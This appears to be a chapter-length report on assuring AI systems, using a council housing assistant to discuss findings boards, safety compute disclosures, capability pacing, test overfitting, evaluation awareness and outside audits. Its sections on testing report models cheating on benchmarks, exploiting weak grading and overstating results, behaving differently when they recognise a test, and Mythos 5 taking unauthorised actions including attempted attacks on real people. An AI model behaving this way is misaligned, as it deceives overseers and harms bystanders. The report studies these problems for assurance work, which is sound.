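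The share of claims with current evidence can fall even if no one has found a fault. When the housing assistant gained its email tool, four of the eight earlier test results expired. If each result supported one claim, the share fell to half or less that day, which gave the team a reason to delay the launch or schedule more tests.

Managers often ask for the number of tests run or findings raised, since both are easy to count. The team can double the number of tests by asking the same 200 questions twice. A rise from ten findings to 30 may mean that the product got worse or that a better red teamer tested it, and the number falls to zero when the red teamer is away. Testers also have a reason to split one fault into five findings if managers reward high numbers, or to leave faults unreported if managers reward low ones.

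### One board with two lines

Suppose the housing assistant has 60 planned features. In each two-week sprint, testers raise 12 findings and developers close nine. After six sprints, the totals look like this:

| Sprint | Features finished, out of 60 | Findings raised | Findings closed | Findings open | Critical findings open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
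| 3 | 30 | 36 | 27 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 39 | 48 | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 48 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 2 |
| 6 | 57 | 72 | 54 | 18 | 3 |

Agile teams often report progress on a burn-up chart, which plots finished work against the total planned. Digital.govt.nz prefers these charts to "percentage complete" estimates and red, amber or green ratings, because they base the forecast on the team's actual pace. On the council's chart, 57 of 60 features are finished and the last three need less than one sprint. The people at the launch meeting will naturally talk about dates, training and publicity.

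Adding the findings to the same line doesn't help much. The team would then have finished 111 of 132 items, or 84%, which makes the product look almost finished. The team has also closed 75% of findings in every sprint, which sounds good even though the number of open findings has grown by three each time.

Adding a second line to the chart for open findings, with the critical ones in a separate colour, changes what the meeting discusses. Suppose the three critical findings are that the assistant can email a tenant's new address to a former partner, that a hidden instruction can add personal details to a message, and that the emergency stop doesn't hold back emails already in the queue. Any one of these stops the release under the council's rules. But all three concern the email tool, so the council could launch the assistant without it while the developers make the repairs, provided that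 no serious finding remains in the rest of the assistant. This option would be easy to miss if the chart showed only features.

The second line would also have been useful earlier, because by the third sprint the open findings had risen three times in a row. If three repairs take about as much work as one feature, the team could have closed all 12 findings in each sprint by building one fewer feature. After six sprints, it would have had 51 features and no open findings.

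If the council wants the whole product, it needs a fix-only period, in which developers stop adding features. With O findings open, c closed per sprint and r new ones raised per sprint, the number of sprints is:

T = O / (c − r)

The result depends heavily on r:

| Closed per sprint | New findings per sprint | Sprints to clear 18 findings |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 15 | 3 | 1.5 |
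| 9 | 12 | Never |

Two sprints is optimistic, because repairs can introduce faults and testers will keep finding old ones. Three sprints, or six weeks, is more sensible. Developers who no longer have features to build may close more than nine findings per sprint, but the formula treats every finding as the same amount of work. If fixing the hidden instruction requires changing the architecture, that repair alone could take longer than the other 17. The full test suite for the release candidate then takes another two weeks.

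### What AI companies disclose

Outsiders mostly see how many staff and how much computing power an AI company devotes to safety. They can't see its list of open findings.

The best-known promise of this kind is OpenAI's. In July 2023 it pledged to give a new "superalignment" team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that it never received the promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests for compute.

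The pledge was hard to check because OpenAI did not publish the amount it had secured or a timetable for handing it over. The pledged compute also became a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's spending on compute has roughly tripled each year. If its compute grew at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 total would be about 0.7% of what the company had three years later (20% divided by 27).

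In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI systems used about 12%. AI systems may have led some of the safety work, so the two figures can't be added together or compared as separate shares.

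Anthropic argues for tracking compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research, as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The company plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A series of measurements would be much more informative than a single week's figure. For example, if safety work uses 6 of 100 units of compute and a large training run adds another 50, the safety share drops from 6% to 4% even though the safety teams use as much compute as before.

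Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported OpenAI's estimate of the compute overhead of its new monitoring in August. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the company's 2023 pledge, which was for research. A 20% overhead means that every 100 units of compute used for monitored work require another 20 for the monitor, which is a sixth of the combined total. An outsider would also need to know how much of its work OpenAI monitors to calculate monitoring's share of the company's total compute.

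The largest recent staffing change is at Anthropic. In November 2026 the company said it was moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Rojas notes that Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from the same teams indefinitely in recent months.

This step is a sacrifice, since these people are among the hardest to replace. Its effect is harder to judge, because an outsider who doesn't know the size of the teams they left can't tell whether 100 people is a third of the capability staff or a twentieth. Newcomers to security may also need months before they are useful. AI systems now do part of the research too, so a count of employees leaves out some of the workforce. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown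 calls* that METR thought AI's help explained much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If AI agents take over the work that the 100 people left behind, capability research may hardly slow down.

### Why shares are weak measures

A company can calculate several safety shares from the same records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their compute, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In their invented example, a company uses 66% of its compute for capability work, 4% for research with little effect on capability, 4% for classifiers that check for misuse and 19% for other customer service. The remaining 7% is idle. The company could report any of these figures:

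| What counts as safety | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research with little effect on capability | All compute | 4% |
| Research with little effect on capability | All research compute | 6% |
| That research and the misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| That research and the misuse classifiers | All research compute and the classifiers | 11% |

All four are correct, so a share without a stated base is close to meaningless. Shares and amounts can also move in opposite directions. You reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. A company growing this fast could cut safety's share of compute spending from 20% to 2% and still spend nine times as much on it ($800 million instead of $87 million). Whether that is an improvement depends on how quickly the danger grows.

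Much of the work is also hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. Better monitoring can catch a misbehaving agent and also give a company the confidence to run many more agents. Suppose 60% of a company's research only improves capability, 6% only improves safety, and 34% does both. Its safety share is 6% or 40%, depending on whether it counts the mixed work as safety.

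Dean and Larsen count mixed work as capability work. This is the right choice if the aim is to slow capability down, because a company could otherwise continue its most useful research under another name. It is less suitable for measuring safety effort, because it would leave out some of the most valuable safety research. They concede that many cases are hard to classify. As a check, they want companies to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, sampled so that larger projects are more likely to appear. A third-party auditor would verify the whole disclosure.

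Misclassification is one of several loopholes they describe. Another is using computers that don't appear in the company's records. They think their basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat, but that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm that a company had cut capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%. But if the 6% refers to all compute, the possible error is larger than the entire safety research budget in their example.

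The share of resources that goes to assurance work, even if perfectly audited, measures effort, which may not reduce risk. A safety team may spend a year's compute on a method that doesn't work. Some valuable work takes very little effort, such as restoring the dataset missing from Claude Opus 4's training or writing a sycophancy test for GPT-4o.

There is still a case for guaranteeing safety research a minimum of compute, because researchers without any can't discover which methods work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk was lower. Gan assumed that safety research produces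 knowledge that lowers later risk, so these results aren't evidence that it does. Gan also found little downside to promising a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless the research also advances capability. Research that serves both purposes is therefore a problem for compute policy as well as for accounting.

Companies could instead publish the measures on the council's board, such as the number of open serious findings, the age of the oldest one, and the share of safety claims with current evidence. Companies can manipulate these measures too, but unlike a share of compute, they describe the problems that remain.

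### Letting capability advance only with safeguards

Another approach is to advance capability only as fast as safeguards progress. The council does this on a small scale by limiting the email tool to 100 accounts until the tests support a wider release.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic made similar proposals on 30 November 2026, which Deutscher (2026) compares in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the government to block new models that pass certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also aims to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people.

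A more specific version came earlier in November from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it in a reply on behalf of Anthropic. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. Companies adopt common limits on capability.
2. For each limit, they state a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.
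3. They may develop models up to the limit.
4. They cross it only after reaching the milestone.

Current safety frameworks link some capability thresholds to safeguards, but each company writes its own framework, and most thresholds concern particular dangers such as biological weapons. A common limit on general capability would apply even if nobody had yet identified the danger. It would also change incentives inside companies, where safety teams now compete with capability teams for staff and compute. If a company could train a stronger model only after reaching a safety milestone, its capability teams would have a reason to want the safety work finished, but also a reason to want an easy milestone.

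Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability pᵢ to the word fragment that actually comes next at position i, its loss over N fragments is:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

A lower loss means better predictions. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely fragments.

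Loss has practical advantages as a limit. A company can measure it throughout pretraining and, Kaplan says, can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of that stage, so it would know in advance that it was approaching the limit. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks that a complete scheme would have to address. He also points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable. Any common limit would need other measurements alongside loss, as Pachocki's proposal allows.

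The safeguards are harder to measure. Suppose the milestone requires a monitor to catch at least 95% of an AI agent's sabotage attempts. Testers could plant attempts and count how many it catches. By the rule of three, the monitor would have to catch about 60 out of 60 to support the 95% claim, and the agent may still find methods that the testers didn't consider.

The test also has to take place before the stronger model exists, and a monitor that works on models below the limit may fail on one above it, as OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests. Setting the limits close together would help, because each new model would then differ less from the last one tested. The company would also have to repeat the test on early snapshots of the new model and be willing to stop training if the monitor failed.

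Someone outside the company would need to check both the limit and the milestone. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Under a system of common limits, the public might likewise learn that a company had reached its milestone without seeing most of the evidence.

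## Can a project trust tests it runs repeatedly on its own system?

The council's board considers a problem fixed once the assistant passes a retest. By then the developers may have run the same 200 eviction questions dozens of times and kept the version of the instructions that scored best. Some of each gain in the score comes from tailoring the instructions to those questions, so the score rises faster than the quality of the advice. A test is also less trustworthy if the model recognises it, or if the people running it want the product to launch.

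### How picking the best score inflates it

Suppose the developers write 20 versions of the instructions, and every version would answer 90% of tenants' questions correctly. On a test of 200 questions, luck typically moves each score up or down by about two percentage points. The developers keep the version with the highest score, which will be about 94% on average. When tenants use that version, it will still answer 90% of their questions correctly.

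| Versions compared | Average best score on 200 questions | Average best score on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 91.1% |
| 20 | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 92.3% |

These figures assume that luck affects each version separately. Versions of the same assistant tend to fail on the same questions, so the real inflation is usually smaller. If σ is the standard deviation of one score and k is the number of versions, the average inflation is at most about σ√(2 ln k). The inflation grows slowly as the team tries more versions, and a longer test reduces it.

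The inflation can be much larger if developers also use the scores to build the next version. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions and a program answers each one by tossing a coin. The best of 100 attempts will score about 59%. Even if the developers see only the total score for each attempt, they can reverse every answer in the attempts that scored below 50%, and then give each question the majority answer from all 100 attempts. The combined answers will score about 71% on this test but about 50% on any other, because the original answers were random.

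Real developers have better reasons for their changes than a coin toss, so they rarely do this badly. But they also see more than total scores, since they usually read every question the assistant got wrong.

### Reusing a hidden test

The usual protection is a held-out test, which the developers cannot see. It stays reliable only if they rarely learn how they did on it. Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to use one more often. Their method, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developers and the hidden cases. For the housing assistant it would work roughly like this:

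1. The program scores each new version on the practice questions and on the hidden ones.
2. If the two scores are close, it reports the practice score, so the developers learn almost nothing about the hidden questions.
3. If the scores are further apart than a set threshold, the practice score is misleading. The program reports the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
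4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The method mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one hidden question can affect what the developers see. With a budget of B, noise of size σ and n hidden questions, replacing one question can change the probability of any set of reports by a factor of at most e^(2B/(σn)). For a budget of 10 and noise of 0.02, or two percentage points, this limit is about 1.1 with 10,000 hidden questions but about 148 with 200, which is too high to give meaningful protection.

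A looser form of the guarantee allows more use of the hidden cases. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of false leads that the method can handle grows with the square of the number of hidden cases. Even so, the method suits companies with huge automated tests better than a council with a few hundred questions. The council would do better to write new questions.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

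By 2019 researchers had spent almost a decade comparing image-recognition models on the same two collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, so these tests were likely to show any damage from reuse. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test for each collection in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They drew pictures from the original sources and copied the original labelling instructions, then ran a wide range of old and new models on the new tests.

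Every model's accuracy fell on the new tests, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 pictures and a margin of error of about one point, so chance could not explain the fall.

Reuse did not seem to explain the drop in scores either. The newest models lost the least, even though they had the most opportunity to fit the old tests. AlexNet, an early model, fell by 12.5 points on ImageNet, and the best model fell by 10.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the ImageNet scores matched the original ones almost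 exactly.

A much-used test still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which helps a team that wants to know which of two versions is better. A fixed pass mark is less reliable, because scores on two tests built the same way differed by 11 points or more. A score of 97% on one set of eviction questions might have been 90% on another set that the lawyer considered equally fair.

The study did not show that reusing a test is always harmless. Overfitting is more likely for the council because its test is much smaller than ImageNet and one team reads each failure and rewrites the instructions to fix it.

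### Fitting a test with a language model

Language models can fit a test in ways the ImageNet study did not cover. For example, a model's training data may include the test or material about it, as Claude Opus 4's training data included transcripts Anthropic had published.

A model that works as an agent can also adapt to a test while taking it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on a benchmark that tempts models to cheat, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Its rate was close to zero on most of the benchmark's tasks.

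The blogger then tried a programming task from a different benchmark, with a higher target score so that the model could not reach it easily. Fable 5.2 exploited flaws in how the task measured performance and tailored its solution to the test cases. Overall, it seemed to exploit weak grading and overstate its results about as much as Opus 5.5, so the improvement on the first benchmark had apparently not carried over. Peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and called it very tentative, but checking any large improvement with a second, unfamiliar test takes little work.

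### Models that notice tests

Fable 5.2 may have behaved differently because it could tell what the tests were for. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and recent models show a lot of it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests. In 96% of cases in one of these tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the same figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

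A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic uses a stricter definition for its own figures. cheema explains that an AI investigator examines the model's internal state, and a second model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The share of audit transcripts that met this threshold was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objected that Anthropic had given little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

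It is not obvious which way a result will be skewed when a model recognises a test. In one task, peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark for agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 would therefore have looked better than it was in a test it recognised.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which they had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct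 and false descriptions changed them in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed a test's purpose wrongly.

These results may be compatible, because peralice's sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. A model that correctly guesses that a test is about honesty may be unusually honest, while one that thinks the test is a puzzle about getting round obstacles may try to get round them. To correct for awareness, a company therefore has to measure the gap for each model, as OpenAI has started to do, rather than take a few points off every score.

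### How much a noticed test proves

Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without breaking a rule. By the rule of three, its rate of violations in such runs is probably below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 clean runs mean only that its violation rate is probably below about 7%. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always say so when it was aware of being tested, so the model probably suspected a test in some of the 40 too, which would raise the limit further.

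Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. During the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, including an attempt to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

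They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a model that wrongly decides it is in a test can do real damage. A company that dismissed every such failure as a product of the test would also be counting the good results and discarding the bad ones.

### Ways to keep a test useful

The council can protect its tests in several ways, all of which have drawbacks. The simplest is to have someone outside the team keep 300 held-out questions and run them only at gates. The developers learn the score and the general type of each error, such as "wrong deadline for a lodger", but don't see the wording of the questions, so they will take longer to find the cause of an error. If the lawyer needs ten minutes to write and check each question, the set will take her 50 hours.

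The set also becomes less reliable with use, because the developers learn something at every gate. The lawyer could replace a quarter of the questions every three months, which would take her about 12 hours each time. The ImageNet study suggests that new questions may be harder than the old ones, so the team should run the previous version of the assistant on them too. Suppose version 1.5 scored 96% on the old set, and version 1.6 scores 94% on a completely new one. If version 1.5 gets only 88% on the new set, version 1.6 is almost certainly better, even though comparing 94% with 96% makes it look slightly worse.

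Red teams also become stale. After six months, testers know which attacks tend to work on the assistant and may stop trying others. Newcomers don't have these habits, but they need a few days to learn the system and will repeat some old work. The council could keep one experienced tester and replace the other every quarter. It shouldn't conclude much from comparing the number of findings before and after a replacement, since some testers are better than others.

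Questions from real tenants are harder to overfit because new ones arrive every day. They also look less like a test than questions written by a lawyer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Real questions raise privacy problems for the council, and an expert has to work out the right answer to each one. Few real questions involve rare emergencies or serious attacks, so the team still needs invented cases for those.

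The most difficult decision is how far developers may use failed cases to improve the system, since using none leaves the faults in place and using all of them leaves no unseen cases for testing the repair. The council can divide the cases for each finding between repair and retesting. When a tester discovers that the assistant gives way to insistent tenants, she writes 20 conversations of that kind, gives ten to the developers and keeps the other ten hidden for the retest. A log records who has seen each case and whether anyone has used it for tuning. The repair may be slightly worse because the developers had only ten examples.

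An AI company needs a similar rule for training. Before a run starts, the company can list the tests that must stay out of the training data and the scoring. Otherwise a good score on those tests is weaker evidence, as with the sycophancy scores that OpenAI used as a reward for GPT-5. The same applies to any check for misbehaviour. Once a company trains a model to pass the check, a pass may mean that the misbehaviour has gone or only that the check no longer detects it, and the company needs a separate test to find out which.

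### Insiders and outsiders

These rules depend on someone enforcing them when the launch is close. The council's own testers know the system best. They remember that emails wait in a queue, they can read the code, and they can tell a developer about a fault the same afternoon. But they work for the person who announced the launch date, and they may share the developers' assumptions. If everyone believes that tenants always log in themselves, nobody will test what happens when a landlord borrows a tenant's phone.

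Outside testers have less to lose from a delay, although a firm that wants another contract still faces some pressure. Their main difficulty is access, which the developer usually controls. Ticong (September 2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had turned down pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 by the UK AI Security Institute. Sources told the Financial Times that the decision had worried people in government and at the institute. The institute did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release. A government tester that can't examine every version can't easily tell when a fault first appeared.

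METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms of access can vary:

- For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions.
- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own report. Anthropic could have removed passages or stopped publication. It did neither, and METR kept its conclusions.
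- For its October study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR had much deeper access but had to accept heavy redactions. METR had the right to disclose them, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The uncensored review by Jurkovic and colleagues is easier for the public to check than the October study, but its authors saw much less. METR's right to disclose redactions is a useful compromise, because readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

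Companies can also give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and should not hold its shares. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic can still require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

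This arrangement removes much of the outsiders' disadvantage, but it also puts them closer to the people whose work they judge and makes them depend on the company for their desks and tools. Short postings would reduce the risk that they come to think like staff, though each new team would have to learn the systems.

### A trial of outside assurance

Outside testers of ordinary products rarely have METR's expertise or access, so they need a method that requires neither. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents one. An assessor interviews everyone from senior managers to the people the system affects, and collects the data, code, models and documents. The assessor then rates each stage of the project on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for how the team worked and what it produced. The final report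 gives the whole system one of four grades, the lowest being "inadequate access to perform the evaluation".

Two of the researchers tried the method on real systems. The first system was a large private company's tool for labelling business documents, and they interviewed four employees there. The second was a public agency's system for allocating housing help, which was still in testing, and they spoke to seven people there. They also showed the method to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance.

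The interviews exposed problems that a test of the model would have missed. The company had built its labelling tool partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and one designer described the tool as "something that no one was asking for". The company never deployed it. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know what effect the model had on people's lives but had no way to find out. Three teams had worked on that system in turn, so some of the knowledge behind early decisions had left with the people who made them.

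The experts mostly liked the method but doubted that companies would volunteer for it. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with accepting outside assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Others thought a version for a particular industry would be more attractive.

The trial is encouraging but small. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, and they found the experts partly through their own contacts. The labelling tool had already been shut down when they examined it. They also did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, although their method requires all three. An assessor who saw this little in a real engagement would arguably have to give the lowest grade. The trial therefore supports the claim that interviews can reveal organisational faults, but not that the method can tell a safe system from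 an unsafe one.

Powell and Oswald's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), written for the Alan Turing Institute, recommended that suppliers describe each system in a standard "system card" for the government customer to assess. Suppliers would do more of the work, and buyers would get the same kinds of information about every product. Buyers would still need the skill to notice vague answers and enough access to check them.

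### Audits that companies have promised or must have

The doubts of Kim's experts about volunteers matter less if audits become compulsory. In September 2026, several leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

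Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that is the first in a US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028. At the current pace, a company could release several models between audits, so the audits will be more useful for checking how the company makes decisions than for checking any particular model.

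### Mixed arrangements

Insiders and outsiders can divide the testing. At the council, developers would run the fast suite after every change. A tester from another department would keep the held-out questions and report to the head of housing, who accepts the residual risk, instead of to the product owner. For red teaming, the council could exchange staff with a neighbouring council for a day each sprint, which costs little and brings in people who don't care about the launch date. It would pay outside security specialists to test only the release candidate.

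The contract with those specialists should give them an access date, a list of what they will see, a fixed fee that doesn't depend on what they find, and the right to send their report straight to the head of housing. If the team delivers the release candidate a week late, the launch should be delayed by a week too. Otherwise the specialists will lose that week of testing.

The UK AI Security Institute's repeated rounds of testing with OpenAI in 2025 probably led to more fixes than a single late audit would have. But after months of weekly rounds, OpenAI had partly fitted the safeguards to one group of testers, so that group's failure to break them was weaker evidence of their security than it would have been at the start. A company that works this closely with an outside team can ask a different team, which took no part in the earlier rounds, to attack the final version.

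## Does testing early and often save time and money?

The usual economic argument for early testing is that a fault can cost 100 times more to fix after delivery than at the start. The American software engineer Barry Boehm made this figure famous, but it comes from a narrow set of projects, and later data do not support it as a general rule.

### Where the "100 times" figure comes from

Boehm described the effect in 1976 and published the best-known chart of it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every later citation back to this book or related work. The chart used data from large systems of the late 1970s at the American companies IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. This was the era of punched cards, when any change to a program was slow. The companies' individual data points are not available,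 and it is unclear whether some of the figures measure working time or money.

Later writers often repeated the claim without adding evidence. For example, Menzies and colleagues found a table in another paper that listed nine "studies" of the effect. Only Boehm's book was based on real project data, and several of the others were invented examples.

Boehm and Basili (2001) narrowed Boehm's claim in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*. They wrote that a late fix is "often" 100 times more expensive than an early one, but that the ratio is nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. They added that good architecture can greatly reduce the ratio even in large, critical systems, because it confines most fixes to small parts of the code.

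### A study of 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, medical devices and consumer applications. The median team had six people, and the median project lasted about two months. Developers recorded when they introduced each fault, when they removed it and how long they worked. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of faults it removed, so their figures include the time spent both finding and fixing faults.

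| Error made during | Median time at the first check | Longest median time at a later check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes | 24 minutes, in unit testing | 3.0 |
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 33 minutes, in integration testing | 2.5 |
| Design | 11 minutes | 17 minutes, in integration testing | 1.5 |
| Coding | 10 minutes | 16 minutes, in acceptance testing | 1.6 |

Only the rise for planning errors was statistically significant. Outliers that took unusually long did not change the results much. The slowest tenth of requirements errors took at least 42 minutes each at the first review and at least 126 minutes in system testing, also a threefold rise.

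These results are strong evidence against a 100-fold rise during development, but weak evidence against a twofold or threefold one, because fix times varied so much that the study could not distinguish 13 minutes from 33. *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a blog post that analyses logged fix times, finds a modest upward trend. On its curve, fix time rises with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery, so a fault found four phases late takes at most about twice as long to fix as one found a phase late.

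A larger limit of the study is that it stops at delivery, while Boehm's highest figures are for faults that users find. Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm's data showed about a 40-fold rise by acceptance testing, so their own projects should have shown part of it.

All 171 teams also used the Team Software Process, a method from the institute where two of the researchers worked. The process requires developers to review their own work with a checklist and then have colleagues inspect it. The teams removed 44% of their faults before coding. The study therefore compares early and late fixes within teams that all reviewed their work early, so it can't show what would have happened to a team that left all its checks until the end.

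### When a late fix is still expensive

Boehm's figures and the newer ones can both be right, because they mostly describe different kinds of repair. A local fix takes about the same amount of work early or late, but a late change of architecture also invalidates earlier test results. Menzies and colleagues use an aircraft carrier to illustrate a similar distinction. Mistakes in the ship's basic design may be too expensive to correct later, but developers can keep changing the software for its lifts and radar displays as long as the connections between the parts are well defined.

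Suppose a fault in the training data will force a company to restart a 100-day pretraining run. If testers find it on day 10 instead of at the end, they save 90% of the run's compute. Tests that use 1% of the compute would save as much as they use, on average, if they had just over a 1% chance of catching such a fault on day 10. The saving disappears if the company would accept the fault or correct it in post-training.

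Repair time also doesn't measure the harm done before the repair. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o quickly and cheaply, but users had already been getting bad advice for several days.

### What the surveys found

In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who run it work together and release small changes often. DORA, a research programme backed by Google Cloud, surveys technology workers about such practices and groups respondents by how quickly and reliably their teams deliver software. According to the abstract of the *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019), the surveys had more than 31,000 respondents over six years, so each year's results rest on fewer people.

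| Practice | Outcome that respondents reported | Size of the association |
|---|---|---|
| An outside board or senior manager must approve significant changes (2019) | Low delivery performance | 2.6 times more likely |
| Staff clearly understand how to get a change approved (2019) | Top ("elite") delivery performance | 1.8 times more likely |
| Security work runs throughout development (2021) | The organisation meets or exceeds its goals | 1.6 times more likely |

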